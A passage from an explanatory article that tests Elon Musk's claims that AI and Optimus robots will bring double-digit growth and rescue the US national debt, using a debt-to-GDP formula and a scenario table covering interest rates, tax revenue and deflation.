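Musk stood by his prediction that AI and Optimus would bring double-digit growth "within a matter of years" when Patel brought it up. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth passes 10% only in the 2030s, and machines in every industry have to improve as fast as computers. Motors, gears and hands have never improved that fast. Double-digit growth is possible if robots learn to do nearly all physical work, but it seems unlikely before the late 2030s given how much Optimus still has to improve.

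### Are robots the only way to pay the national debt?

Patel asked why Musk had bothered to cut government spending at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in 2025 if growth was about to take off. Musk said he had wanted to buy time. Without AI and robots, he said, America was "1000% going to go bankrupt", and nothing else would solve the national debt. Mowshowitz thought this didn't answer Patel's question, but buying time is a coherent reason if the robots are late.

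The debt was $38.5 trillion in February 2026, with interest of about $1 trillion a year, according to Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*. Part of that is money the government owes to its own funds, such as Social Security. The rest, which it owes to investors, is roughly equal to a year's GDP. Economists usually follow this ratio, because a larger economy can support a larger debt:

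**next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + i) ÷ (1 + g) + p**

Here i is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth of GDP in dollars, including inflation, and p is the deficit before interest as a share of GDP. Growth helps by making the economy larger relative to the old debt. Starting from 100% of GDP, and with round numbers close to recent ones in the first row, the equation gives:

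| Case | Growth in dollars | Interest rate | Deficit before interest | Debt after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot boom | 4% | 3.5% | 3% | 125% of GDP |
| Three points more growth | 7% | 3.5% | 3% | 98% |
| The same, with higher interest rates | 7% | 6.5% | 3% | 125% |
| The same, with less tax revenue | 7% | 3.5% | 6% | 124% |
| 10% real growth, 2% inflation | 12% | 3.5% | 3% | 67% |
| 10% real growth, prices falling 8% a year | 1.2% | 3.5% | 3% | 158% |

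Three extra points of growth would be enough to stop the ratio rising if interest rates stayed the same, but they probably would not. Economists generally expect faster growth to raise rates, because companies want to borrow more to build robots and factories, and people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. The government's interest costs would rise gradually as it replaced maturing bonds with new ones. If rates eventually rose as much as growth did, most of the benefit would disappear.

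Robots could also strain the federal budget. Income and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. If robots shift income from workers to owners, the government will have to tax the owners more to collect the same share of GDP. A "universal high income" would add an enormous expense.

The last row of the table is awkward for Musk because he predicts falling prices himself. Ma reports that in November 2025 Musk said AI and robots would probably cause significant deflation because the money supply could not grow as fast as output. Falling prices make a fixed debt harder to repay. The debt could then grow faster than GDP in dollars even if the economy produced two and a half times as much in ten years. The Federal Reserve would try to prevent this by cutting interest rates and creating money. It can create money very quickly, so deflation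 on that scale seems unlikely.

Musk has some support for his alarm, though less for his remedy. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, warned in January 2026 that "some form of crisis is almost inevitable" without a change of course, and described six kinds of fiscal crisis. Ma points out that an outright default is less likely, because America borrows in its own currency and the Federal Reserve can buy its bonds. Inflation or a sharp rise in interest rates would be more likely.

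The government could also stabilize the debt without robots. With growth at 4% and interest at 3.5%, the debt would stay at 100% of GDP if the government cut its deficit before interest from 3% of GDP to about 0.5%. That would take nearly $800 billion a year in higher taxes or lower spending, which would be very unpopular but needs no new technology. Musk told Patel that one DOGE reform, requiring a budget code on every payment from the main Treasury computer, would probably save $100 billion to $200 billion a year. If he is right, that would cover between an eighth and a quarter of the amount needed.
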